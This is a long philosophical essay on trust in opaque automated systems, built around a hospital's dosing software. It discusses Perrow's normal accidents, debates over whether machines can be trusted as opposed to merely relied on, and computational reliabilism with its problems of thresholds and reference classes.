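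Newman could answer that hidden code is still knowable, since the programmer can open the function and read it. That is a good answer for a program with fifty modules. If it has fifty thousand, she can read any of them but not all of them, and some faults appear only when several modules interact. Well-built software can therefore still be opaque, though Newman seems right that much of the opacity in actual software is avoidable. Good design can ensure that someone understands each module, but each engineer then has to rely on colleagues for nearly everything else. Durán and Formanek instead seek to justify trust in a result by the reliability of the process that produced it, which does not require anyone to follow every step.

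### Following and controlling

People can often stop a system that they cannot follow. Wood and Rebera imagine security officers who use an opaque program to flag possible threats. It flags an unarmed man, for reasons that nobody could have predicted. An officer checks the video, sees that he has no weapon, and does nothing. If the same program were built into an autonomous weapon and sent beyond radio range, it would be just as opaque, but people could no longer control it or correct the mistake.

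In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about disasters in high-risk technologies, the sociologist Charles Perrow described two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that the operators cannot see or cannot understand at the time. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, some serious accidents are to be expected however careful people are.

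One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After a fault in the cooling system, a relief valve opened to lower the reactor pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half the reactor core melted.

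The operators could have closed the backup valve much earlier, but they didn't know they needed to. Working controls can therefore be useless when people can't follow what the system is doing. Tight coupling made the problem worse, because the core kept heating up while the operators tried to work out what was happening.

Perrow also gave examples of each property without the other. He classed universities as complex but loosely coupled. Nobody can foresee how a new degree requirement will affect every department, but staff usually have months to notice a problem and change the rule. He classed dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple. Engineers may understand why a dam is giving way and still be unable to hold back the water.

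A hospital that cannot make its dosing software easier to follow may still be able to loosen the coupling by holding each non-urgent bag for twenty minutes before sending it to the ward, which would give the pharmacist time to withdraw it. The delay would not explain the dose, so it would help only if she could recognise a wrong one.

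## Can a system itself be trusted, or only the people behind it?

Suppose the twenty-minute delay fails to catch an error, and a child on the ward gets ten times the right dose of a painkiller. The child recovers, but the parents are furious. They could reasonably blame the supplier, the hospital or the pharmacist. If they shouted at the dosing machine, people would attribute it to distress. Many philosophers think trust works the same way, so the parents could have trusted the people who made and ran the system but only relied on the machine. Others think people can trust objects, even ones as simple as a rope.

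### The case for trusting only people

Baier points out in *Trust and Antitrust* that people often rely on others they no longer trust. After someone poisons food on a shop's shelves, customers may have to keep buying there. They can count on new security guards to frighten poisoners away, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. But they trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. Baier therefore describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill, rather than on their habits, fear or greed.

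Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose routine was so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. This is even more true of the dosing machine, since it has no attitude at all towards the people who depend on it.

People can trust someone without expecting goodwill from them. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites O'Neill's counterexample of a patient who trusts a doctor simply for her professionalism and expects no goodwill from her. Most philosophers of trust have since dropped the emphasis on goodwill, but they still hold that trusting someone means attributing a motive, a commitment or something similar to them, which only makes sense if they are an agent.

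Suppose a colleague agrees to cover the pharmacist's counter at noon and doesn't turn up. Holton would say that she trusted him if she took the "participant stance", from which people praise, blame and hold one another responsible. She was then ready to feel betrayed if he didn't come and grateful if he did. For the philosopher Karen Jones, a trustworthy person treats other people's dependence on her as a reason to do what they are depending on her to do, and the colleague failed because he did not treat the pharmacist's dependence that way. For Katherine Hawley, the pharmacist trusted her colleague because she believed he had a commitment and relied on him to meet it.

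Hawley's account fits the earlier cases. O'Neill's doctor has professional commitments regardless of how she feels about the patient, and Kant never committed to telling his neighbours the time. The account also explains why distrust is more than the absence of trust. The pharmacist doesn't trust the hospital's gardener to check her doses, but she doesn't distrust him either, because checking them isn't his job.

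The dosing software fails all these tests. It cannot take part in praise and blame, is not aware that anyone is relying on it, and has made no commitments. The supplier may pass, because on these accounts companies and other organised groups can have commitments.

The distinction also has a practical use. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) discusses an argument by the philosopher Pepijn Al, which builds on the point, illustrated earlier by the teenager and the family car, that being trusted can motivate people but not software. Someone deciding how to get good work out of the people and things around her therefore has reason to distinguish between them.

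Betrayal is a less dependable test of trust than this literature suggests. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and that later philosophers mostly forgot the second half. If a goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post and the defender doesn't, he has let the goalkeeper down but hardly betrayed him. A journal editor may feel annoyed when an author misses a deadline, but might well feel betrayed if the author sent the promised article to a rival journal, because their arrangement called for some loyalty. On this view, to trust someone is to make oneself reliant on them within a joint enterprise, and betrayal is possible only in enterprises that depend on loyalty.

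This correction is convincing, and it still treats trust as something between people, but it makes it harder to separate people from machines by how we ordinarily speak. Few people would say their car had betrayed them, but many would say it had let them down. Proponents of the agent-only view need to explain why the goalkeeper means this literally and the driver doesn't. They can point to what the defender was supposed to do for the team, but that explanation depends on the defender's commitment and very little on the feeling of betrayal.

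### The people behind the machine

If people can trust only agents, those who say they trust a machine may really be trusting its makers. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg defends a view like this. As Nguyen describes it, people hold designers to account when their products fail, so someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone really feels betrayed by the company that made it.

In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel calls this sort of trust "linear but indirect". A patient meets her surgeon, but a driver crossing a bridge almost never meets the engineers who designed it. She deals with them through the bridge. Nickel suggests finding out whom people had been trusting by looking at whom they blame after an accident.

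In 1907, a bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed and killed dozens of workers. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended a cantilever design beyond its earlier limits without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site who could see the structure straining. The public lost confidence in Cooper and in engineers generally. After Volkswagen's diesel scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people distrusted companies and government regulators as well as, or instead of, engineers. Nickel attributes this change partly to the spread of responsibility for technological hazards. Governments took on more of it during the twentieth century, and large companies and auditors have taken on some over the last forty years.

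The phrase "the people behind the system" can therefore cover many people. For the dosing machine, it includes the supplier's programmers and managers, whoever approved the product, and the hospital committee that bought it. A parent may not be able to name any of them. The parent can still trust them, since Baier allows for trust that the trusting person is unconscious of or that the other party never hears about. But such trust is very general, more like an expectation that somebody competent has taken care of things.

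Nguyen has two objections to explaining trust in objects as trust in their makers. One is that some artefacts have developed beyond their makers' ability to understand or control them. His examples are machine-learning algorithms that puzzle the people who built them, and social networks that have grown in ways the companies running them did not intend. This objection has limited force. Even if the supplier cannot explain why the machine chose 40 milligrams, the pharmacist can trust the supplier to test the system honestly, warn hospitals about its limits and withdraw it if it goes wrong.

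His other objection is better. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know whether that rope is still sound after everything that has happened to it, and does not need to think about the manufacturer's intentions. The climber may think the manufacturer is excellent and still leave the rope at home. Similarly, the pharmacist may trust the supplier completely but refuse to send out a bag because someone at the hospital has been editing the table of drug concentrations.

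Goldberg's defenders could reply that she has simply stopped trusting whoever edited the table. That reply fits the hospital case, but if the climber has stored and used the rope himself, there is nobody else for him to distrust. The rope example shows that judging an object is separate from judging its makers, but not that judging it favourably amounts to trust, since the climber might only think the rope reliable.

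Nickel himself thinks that trust in engineers cannot fully explain trust in automated systems. The pharmacist relies on the machine to work out each dose, and the engineers she supposedly trusts don't do that. The explanation would also apply equally well to a bannister, so it could not show what is special about automation.

Nickel considers whether human-like features make it possible to trust a system itself. Reviews of research on automation advise designers to make systems polite and to pay attention to the eye movements and even the chin shape of on-screen characters. These features may lead people to treat a machine as a person, but they are only on the surface. Nickel gives more weight to what the systems do. They take in information, represent the world and draw conclusions, so people can judge them right or wrong as well as working or broken. He concludes that the people who make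 the systems, the human-like cues and this kind of complexity together make it plausible that people really do trust some automated systems, though perhaps in a thinner sense than they trust one another.

The last of these considerations seems weaker than he suggests. A bathroom scale also represents something, and can represent it wrongly, but hardly anyone thinks relying on one takes a special attitude. The dosing machine does more, because it settles a question that the hospital used to leave to a professional's judgement. This is closer to Nickel's 2022 account, which Viehoff summarises. In that account, trusting something means giving it discretion over a matter of value, while expecting both that it will serve its purpose and that it ought to. The pharmacist can direct that expectation at the machine, but if the machine fails, she directs any blame at its designers.

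Baier's account of trust between people already included discretion. A babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple has gone beyond what the parents trusted him to do, however kindly he meant it. A dosing system might go beyond its job in a similar way if an update led it to replace one drug with another as well as calculate the amount. The parents can blame the babysitter, who could have realised he was overstepping, but in the system's case the people who wrote and approved the update should have realised it.

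### Trusting the ground

Nguyen thinks people can trust an object in a way that has nothing to do with its makers. His first example is the ground, which has no maker. On an ordinary walk, he thinks about other things and doesn't consider whether the ground will hold him. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he examines the ground before each step and then puts his weight on it anyway. He relies on the ground in both places, but he trusts it only on the ordinary walk.

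On his account, to trust something to do a job is to have an "unquestioning attitude" about whether it will do it. This means being disposed to accept straight away that it will, and to deflect questions about that acceptance when they come up. He takes this structure from Holton's theory of resolutions, in which a person who resolves to give up smoking intends not to smoke and also intends not to let later temptations change her mind. People with limited time and attention need to treat some questions as settled, and trust lets them do this with things outside themselves, as resolutions do with their own intentions.

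Someone can firmly believe that a thing will work without having this attitude toward it. If she reaches that belief by weighing the evidence every morning, she doesn't trust the thing in this sense. The attitude can still rest on evidence. The pharmacist could spend a month studying the supplier's test records before deciding to trust the system, and deciding to trust it would then mean deciding to stop questioning it. Strong enough evidence would make her question it again, but one slightly odd label would not.

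A person can also trust something while asking general questions about its reliability. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher, Esi, who studies how often human memory fails and admits that her own is no exception. She still trusts her memory, because she never wonders whether she is right about what she had for breakfast. The pharmacist could likewise read every report on faults in dosing software and still trust hers, as long as she didn't apply those doubts to the bag in front of her.

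On this account, distrust is a disposition to keep asking questions. Between trust and distrust is a neutral state in which a person neither looks for doubts nor resists them. Nguyen says he trusts pavements, distrusts ice, and is neutral about grassy plains, where he walks without thinking until he comes to a bumpy patch.

Evidence alone may not produce the attitude. Many beginners at rock climbing know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and have chosen a careful partner to hold the other end, but they still worry halfway up the wall. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them climb slightly above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until it bores them, then do the same from a little higher. Afterward, they rely on the rope no more than before, since it was always all that would stop a fall, but they have stopped thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb.

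Nguyen found the reverse change in himself after another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. He says his opinion of other drivers' goodwill and responsiveness had not changed, and he depended on them just as much, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. A defender of the agent-only view might say he had lost some confidence in their competence, and perhaps he had. But people who know the accident statistics well can also be nervous for months after a crash, which is hard to explain as a change of opinion about anyone.

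### How an object could betray someone

Nguyen accepts that feeling betrayed is a sign of trust, and notes that many people say objects have betrayed them. Betty Berzon, an earthquake survivor, wrote that being betrayed by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery". People also speak of their memory or their shaking hands betraying them. The theories of Baier, Jones and Hawley can't explain why a memory's failure hurts so much, because a memory has no goodwill and makes no promises.

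His explanation is that people treat their memory as part of themselves. They act on what they remember without checking it, and if their memory fails, a part of them has stopped working with the rest. When they don't question a tool, they make it part of their own activity in much the same way, which is what he means by trust integrating objects into a person's agency. This explains why people react more sharply when a car's steering fails than when a shelf collapses, because the steering had been almost an extension of the driver's hands. Farmers rely on the weather without making it part of how they act, so they feel disappointed by a drought but not betrayed. Mayer and colleagues also denied that farmers trust the weather, though for a different reason.

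The comparison with memory shows that people feel more than disappointment, but it is less clear that they feel betrayed. Someone whose friend has betrayed her normally thinks that the friend has wronged her, and hardly anyone thinks that about a memory or a steering column. Nguyen grants most of this. He calls the reaction to a failed part "alienation", which he describes as a type of betrayal or at least something close to it, and he denies that simple objects deserve moral criticism. He also says that he is much less sure of the details of his account than he is that the attitude exists. His view is therefore easier to combine with Baier's than it first appears, and people can trust a friend in her sense, a rope in his, and a doctor in both.

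Viehoff offers a simpler reply for those who think objects can be trusted, that the emotion common to all failures of trust is surprise at a sudden reversal of expectations. This seems too weak, because a shelf that has held books for twenty years will surprise its owner when it falls, yet by Nguyen's own description the owner is only annoyed.

The account explains a real danger, whatever the right name for the reaction. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whichever of them is at the shop buys everything on it without asking who added an item or why. This saves effort, but if either of them makes a mistake, or the company that stores the list changes it, the shopper will buy the wrong thing. The efficiency and the vulnerability both come from skipping the check, so they can't remove the vulnerability without losing some of the efficiency.

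The danger grows with an object's complexity. A ladder changes little from day to day, but a search engine contains components from thousands of sources, and its owners can revise it without its users noticing, even though those users let it direct their attention. A fitness tracker may even change what its wearer wants, if she starts exercising to raise a score. Nguyen calls people "technologically gullible" if they eagerly take up such devices without considering how those devices might influence them. The pharmacist would face the same danger if an update changed how the system adjusts doses for poor kidney function, because she wouldn't notice the change unless she started questioning the doses.

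In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, Tallant (2019) agrees that people really trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight, and considers this a challenge to the orthodox view. According to Viehoff, Tallant thinks such trust is a mistake because it comes from attributing to the ladder features that only an agent has. On this view, someone who fully understood what a ladder is would speak of trusting it only as a figure of speech.

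This is a fair criticism of a driver who thinks her old car will start because it doesn't want to disappoint her. It doesn't apply to someone who climbs a ladder thinking only about the blocked gutter, because she attributes nothing to the ladder. Whether she should trust it, in Nguyen's sense, depends on whether the rungs are sound and how often she ought to check them.

### Choosing a concept

The two sides still classify some people differently. If Kant's neighbours had stopped wondering whether he would appear and just set their clocks by him, they trusted him by Nguyen's standard, but Baier denies this. The people the philosopher Emma Gordon describes, who seem to trust someone while checking on them, fit the agent-only accounts better. Because of such cases, Viehoff doubts that both sides can be right about a single concept, although he allows that the word "trust" might name several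 things.

He proposes asking which concept of trust would serve people best, rather than what the word already means. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that fitted their best theories of how planets form and excluded Pluto. He wants a concept that separates trust from mere reliance, helps explain why people trust and cooperate, makes sense of how they feel when trust fails, and clarifies what distrust is.

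Viehoff finds neither concept of trust clearly better, as long as everyone understands the one they are using. A concept that applies only to agents is better for dealings between people, where it matters whether someone has made a promise or merely has a habit. A wider concept is better for dealings with technology, where it matters whether people rely on a device warily or have built it into everything they do. The two concepts also give different but equally sensible explanations of cooperation. Under the first, people cooperate because they respond to one another's trust. Under the second, they cooperate because they stop checking on one another and get on with the job.

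In practice, many people have no clear concept of what it means to trust a machine, and most of the serious objections to trusting machines start from this. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people who speak of trusting AI may be deceived about what it can do, and that such talk can obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it. Al worries that talk of trust suggests developers share responsibility with their systems, or have none. A hospital might put up a poster saying "You can trust our dosing system". Patients might take this to mean that something is looking out for them, and after an accident a spokesman could say that the system had made an error, as though no further explanation were needed.

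Viehoff replies that such confusion may be rarer than the critics assume, and cites research in which people who rated AI agents for trustworthiness were no more inclined to hold them fully responsible. He adds that where people are confused, one could correct their idea of trust instead of telling them not to apply the word to machines. His main reply is that a ban on trusting machines is also a ban on distrusting them. If patients may only decline to rely on a system, they lose a word for suspicion and anger that they may need when a large company is pressing the system on them. Talking about trust and distrust can also show designers that people expect them to meet a standard. He therefore sees some advantage in a moderate view like Nickel's, which lets people trust a machine but keeps the idea that it ought to do its job.

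He admits that the argument depends on predictions about how people will use words, which are hard to make. The loss may also be smaller than he thinks. A patient who isn't allowed to distrust the dosing machine can still call it dangerous and say that she distrusts the company selling it, which can answer her. But if the company were honest and the machine were bad, "I distrust your company" would be false and unfair. She could say "Your machine is dangerous" if she knew that it was. "I distrust your machine" is useful when she doesn't know and wants somebody to find out.

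### After the overdose

Whether the parents are right to blame anyone for the overdose depends on what happened before it. If the supplier knew about the fault and hid it, the parents are right to feel betrayed by the supplier. If the supplier had warned that nobody had tested the system on young children, and the hospital used it on them anyway, the hospital is to blame. If everyone took reasonable care, and the error came from a rare combination of conditions that no sensible set of tests would have covered, the parents are owed an explanation and probably compensation, but nobody has betrayed them.

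To sort out these cases, an inquiry needs to know who had undertaken to do what, what they knew, and what they could have done. It doesn't need to decide whether the parents' attitude to the machine was trust or reliance. That dispute is about words, and Nguyen, Nickel and Hawley could all accept the same findings. The choice of words would matter only if it made the inquiry less likely to look for the people responsible.

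People remain accountable even if a machine can be an object of trust. Nickel proposes two conditions for such trust to be warranted. First, the user needs some evidence that the system does its job well, such as her own experience with it. Second, she would have to accept the reasons that influenced the system as good ones, given her own interests, if she knew them and thought them over. Suppose the supplier had set the machine to choose whichever dose in the approved range used the fewest vials. The doses might all be safe, but the pharmacist would object if she found out why the machine had chosen them. Nickel infers that engineers should not deceive users about the grounds for trust, and may have a duty to give them the information they need to judge those grounds.

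Whether people trust a system or rely on it warily affects what they notice. Two pharmacists might send out the same four hundred bags, one trusting the system and the other wary of it. The wary pharmacist is more likely to stop a bag with ten times the right dose, but also more likely to be exhausted by late afternoon.

The right response to a failure also depends on what failed. After the overdose, the pharmacist should go back to questioning the machine's doses, even if nobody was at fault. If the supplier was at fault and apologises sincerely, the parents may have a reason to forgive the supplier and eventually trust it again. But the pharmacist would still have no reason to send out the next bag unchecked until somebody had found and fixed the error.

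## When is it reasonable to rely on a process no one can follow?

Suppose the supplier finds and repairs the fault that caused the overdose. The pharmacist must then decide whether to rely on the system again, even though no one can follow all of its calculations. A sceptic might tell her that she should never have believed any of the doses, because a person is justified in believing a calculated result only if somebody has checked every step that led to it. Nobody can check every step of a large computation, so on this view nobody is justified in believing its result.

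This conclusion would also apply to weather forecasts, the stress calculations for most new bridges and the balance on a bank statement. Few people will accept it, but the sceptic can fairly ask where the argument goes wrong. Some philosophers reply that people should insist on systems whose workings they can see. Others, including Durán and Formanek, deny that justification requires seeing the steps. They compare the problem to one that mathematicians faced in the early twentieth century, when they had to defend the general methods they used to prove claims about all whole numbers. Durán and Formanek want to defend the processes behind computed results in the same way.

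### The case for transparency

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust. He is writing about deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and doubts that current tools make these networks clear to most observers. He therefore suggests making the people and institutions around a network more trustworthy, so that people can trust the network through them. This concedes a good deal to the view that trust does not require transparency, because a pharmacist who trusts the software because she trusts the hospital's testing has not seen how the software works.

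Doboszewski and Elder quote David Watson, who asked in 2022 how anyone can be sure a model is right without knowing why it predicts what it does. This matters in practice because someone who knows why a system works can often tell when it will stop working. The pharmacist could not foresee an error in units from the software's past successes, but if she could see that it read each patient's weight as kilograms, she would know to hold every bag on the day the hospital switched its records to pounds.

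People may also want reasons for the sake of fairness. Doboszewski and Elder accept that a defendant may deserve to know why COMPAS, the program that estimates reoffending, gave him a high score, and to have some assurance that his race played no part. An accurate score doesn't give him that assurance. This is a good reason to want transparency in courts even if the sceptic is wrong about justified belief.

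It is hard to say how to explain a program's predictions. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes LIME, a tool that explains a single prediction by building a simple model of how the program behaves in similar cases. If the program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Doboszewski and Elder report Cynthia Rudin's objection that such tools only imitate the program, so they show how it might have reached its result, not how it did. Watson thinks that it is often unclear what these tools are explaining, that their developers pay too little attention to severe testing, and that an explanation should be an exchange with the person who wants it.

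Rudin would rather build understandable models from the start. She argues that this takes more expert work but usually sacrifices little or no accuracy. Where she is right, a hospital has no good reason to buy the opaque system. The sceptic's challenge still applies to opaque systems that nobody has managed to replace with understandable ones.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek call their answer *computational reliabilism*, which they adapt from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this view, a person who believes a proposition at a given time as a result of a reliable computer simulation is justified in believing it at that time, even if they have not followed the simulation's steps.

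A process is reliable, in this sense, if it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, while an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck. Even a reliable machine can occasionally make a bad cup.

In Goldman's version, *S* doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. That seems right for a child who learns arithmetic from a sound textbook, but it wouldn't help a hospital choose between two suppliers who both claim to sell reliable software. Durán and Formanek therefore add that anyone who thinks a process is reliable must be able to give reasons. They name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

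Engineers verify a program by checking whether it solves its equations correctly. They validate it by comparing its results with measurements, to see whether the equations describe the world well enough for the intended use. A dosing program might carry out its formula perfectly and still overdose premature babies because the formula is wrong for them. Verification would miss this, but validation against the babies' blood results could catch it. Durán and Formanek consider these methods stronger than expert opinion because they depend on mathematics.

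Robustness analysis compares different models to see which results they share. Durán and Formanek describe how Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy in two ways. One simulation represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but the share of the population infected was larger in the second, by 5 to 10%, because it treated people within an area as mixing evenly. The comparison gives researchers more reason to trust the predicted timing than the predicted size. But it cannot rule out mistakes in what the simulations had in common, such as their initial conditions.

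The history of a technique also matters, including its failures. Durán discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients radiation overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop an overdose. Programmers who know this history can avoid repeating these mistakes. But Durán and Formanek point out that a good record in one field may not carry over to another.

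Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement alone a rather weak reason to trust a simulation, since it may be idiosyncratic, but they give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. A surprising result may also be correct, so experts who reject everything outside the range they expect will sometimes reject a discovery.

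Each source has to be reliable too. A simulation that needs random numbers can go wrong because the program supplying them doesn't produce random ones. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain of reliable processes, and admit that they cannot say where it ends. O'Neill's regress of auditors had no natural end either. This is less of a problem if the reasons come from different places. The pharmacist's blood results and the supplier's mathematical checks could both be misleading, but probably not because of the same mistake.

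Durán's 2025 preprint extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general, especially machine learning. He groups the evidence, which he now calls "reliability indicators", under technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into the algorithm, and how a wider community tests and debates its results. He also stresses that reliability is a propensity as well as a track record. A dosing system that has only ever treated adults might have a perfect record and still be likely to fail on children. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026), the published version, keeps the central claim that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm generated it.

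Durán's main example shows why he thinks performance is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used more than 1,850 identity photographs to train a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. (Durán reads this as about 95% of faces classified correctly. The score, though still high, measures how well the network ranks one group above the other.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photographs.

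Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. Crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's categories had no connection with what researchers know about either. Learning that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would not help, since that would explain the label without supporting it. He allows that defenders of transparency could answer that inspecting the network would expose the mistake. They would have a point, since seeing inside a program may be enough to discredit its results even though it is not enough to justify them.

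The example also raises a problem for reliabilism. If the network did classify nearly all faces correctly, it would seem to meet the original condition of producing true beliefs most of the time. Durán could say that justification requires more than reliability, but then the view would no longer be simple reliabilism. Or he could say that the network would probably fail on a larger and more varied set of faces, which he does suspect. This seems the better reply, because when nobody can think of a reason why a method should work, its past success is weaker evidence that it will keep working.

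A program can also predict something different from what its users think it predicts. Durán describes a system that predicted the risks of patients with pneumonia and rated asthmatics as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate given the care that asthmatics had received, but doctors assumed that the system was comparing patients who got the same care. A doctor who sent asthmatics home because of the rating would be putting them in danger.

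Durán's wider list of indicators helps with cases like these, but he doesn't say how to weigh indicators that conflict. If a dosing system did well in trials but two respected pharmacologists distrusted it, both facts would count under his list, and the hospital would still have to decide which mattered more.

### Imaging a black hole

Astronomers have faced this kind of decision with the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world that together approach the resolution of a single telescope the size of the Earth. Each pair of telescopes samples a small part of the information needed for an image of a black hole. The samples are noisy and leave large gaps, so very different images would fit the same data. Astronomers choose among them using imaging algorithms that add assumptions, such as that brightness varies smoothly. The picture may then show those assumptions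 instead of the black hole.

Astronomers used several imaging methods, and varied the settings of each, to produce images of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Most of the images showed a ring, whichever method had produced them. The bright spots on the ring moved when the method or settings changed. The team therefore trusted the ring and treated the positions of the spots as artefacts.

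Doboszewski and Elder argue that the same strategy could justify relying on an opaque method. As with the hospital's two dosing systems, agreement between independent methods is evidence for the result, even if nobody can follow one of them. Someone has to show that the methods are independent, but that usually takes much less knowledge than following every step.

The team has a practical reason to want faster methods, even opaque ones. It collects data faster than it can analyse them, and an image published in 2024 used observations from 2018. Machine learning might clear the backlog. Doboszewski and Elder set four conditions for relying on it:

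1. The training data must be varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers must keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
3. They must test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means.
4. The method's results must agree with those of independent methods or other independent evidence.

The conditions on training data and bias always apply. Testing in a known domain makes it reasonable to use the method for repeated observations of familiar objects. In a new domain, researchers may have nothing established to test the method against, so they need independent agreement.

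One cosmology project shows why varied training data matter. Researchers trained a program to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of a single galaxy, and its estimates were accurate to within about 10%. But a program trained on one family of simulations failed on another, and it was hard to find out why because the program's workings were opaque.

In a case that went better, 11,482 volunteers searched images from the Hubble Space Telescope and found 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers used the volunteers' classifications to train an opaque program, which then flagged 2,487 more possible trails in the full archive. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the program's opacity raised no further worry about its reliability. That seems right, but only about 68% of the program's finds passed the scientists' check, so the scientists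 deserve much of the credit for the result. Their check also didn't measure how many trails the program missed.

Doboszewski and Elder find that opacity does cause harm in the simulations of hot, magnetised gas that astronomers use to interpret images of the black hole Sagittarius A\*. The astronomers compared their models with eleven measurements drawn from observations, and no model matched all eleven. Six looked successful at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The models might leave out some of the physics, one of the measurements might be wrong, or the numerical methods might be at fault. Because the astronomers cannot trace how each assumption affects the results, they don't know what to fix.

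This opacity can spread to other methods. An imaging program called PRIMO learned from 30,720 snapshots of such simulations and produced a sharper picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87. PRIMO itself is fairly easy to understand, but it fills gaps in the data with patterns from the simulations, so it can inherit their faults. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about Sagittarius A\* than about M87, where a clear class of simulations does match the observations.

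Doboszewski and Elder think that if researchers can establish the reliability of opaque methods for something as remote as a black hole, they can probably do so for more accessible things. This is plausible if we consider only the evidence. But astronomers can leave the position of a bright spot undecided for ten years, and, as Doboszewski and Elder note, a mistake is unlikely to cause anyone serious harm. When the pharmacist's independent checks disagree, a patient is waiting for a dose and could be harmed by a wrong one.

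### Reliable for whom, and in which cases?

She also has to interpret what the system tells her. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses a robot that could help police explore a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may take this to mean the object is certainly a door. Someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious and may look again. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the inexperienced officer's way of forming beliefs from it is less reliable.

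Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism should apply to the whole process that leads to a belief, including what the user does with the output. They note that Durán has since accepted a broader idea of the process, so their conclusion amends his view more than it refutes it. In practice, a hospital needs to test its software and also find out what its pharmacists do when the software is wrong, because patients depend on both.

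Schmidt and Blatt's other main criticism is that Durán and Formanek never say how often a process must be right to count as reliable. It must at least be right more often than wrong, but 51% accuracy would be absurdly low for choosing drug doses. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold depends on the moral stakes, and that different kinds of error need separate limits. A program that checks for skin cancer might reasonably raise many false alarms if this helps it avoid missing a melanoma.

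Coleman's formula gives a rough idea of how much the threshold can vary. For chemotherapy with the earlier loss-to-gain ratio of 500, a dose must have more than a 99.8% chance of being right. If the ratio for a vitamin is only 5, about 83% is enough. A system that is right 95% of the time for both would be reliable enough for the vitamin but far too risky for the chemotherapy.

Some philosophers would object that stakes affect what people should do but not what they are justified in believing. The evidence for the two doses is equally good, so on this view the pharmacist has equal reason to believe that each is correct, but should send out only the vitamin. She should hold back the chemotherapy on either view, so the dispute matters little for Schmidt and Blatt, who think computational reliabilism should guide responsible action.

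Another difficulty with the 95% figure is what philosophers call the *generality problem*. Any single use of a system belongs to many types of process, which may differ in reliability. The same bag is an output of the dosing system, an output for a child, and an output for a premature baby with poor kidney function. Someone who says the system is reliable has to say which type they mean.

Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 orders, of which 900 are common and 100 are rare:

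| Orders | Number | Correct doses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Rare | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% |

The overall figure is correct, but it would badly mislead the parents of a child with a rare order, whose chance of a wrong dose is 40%. Rare orders are a tenth of the total but account for 40 of the 58 errors. The figure also depends on who the patients are. If the hospital moved the system to a specialist ward where nine orders in ten were rare, its accuracy would fall to 63.8% without any change to the software.

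Durán recognises that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, though he does not discuss the problem by name. He mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Some of the mismatch may reflect different medical customs rather than errors, but a hospital in Seoul couldn't assume that the program's American record applied to its own patients.

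The cases can be divided more finely, but only up to a point. A class that contained only today's order for one baby would have an accuracy of either 0 or 100%, and nobody would know which until it was too late. It is more useful to choose the narrowest class that the pharmacist can recognise in advance and for which the hospital has enough results to estimate the error rate. If she cannot tell rare orders from common ones, 94.2% is the best figure she has, but a specialist who can should use a different one. This does not solve the philosophical problem, because it makes reliability depend on what the user knows, but Schmidt and Blatt have already given a reason to accept that.

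### Rare errors and missing explanations

An error rate doesn't measure how bad the errors are, even if it is accurate and covers the right class of patients. Suppose one dosing system is wrong once in 1,000 doses, always by a few per cent, and another is wrong once in 10,000, but gives ten times the right dose each time. Over the hospital's 146,000 doses a year, the first would make 146 small errors and the second about fifteen potentially fatal ones, so any sensible hospital would prefer the first even though it is wrong more often.

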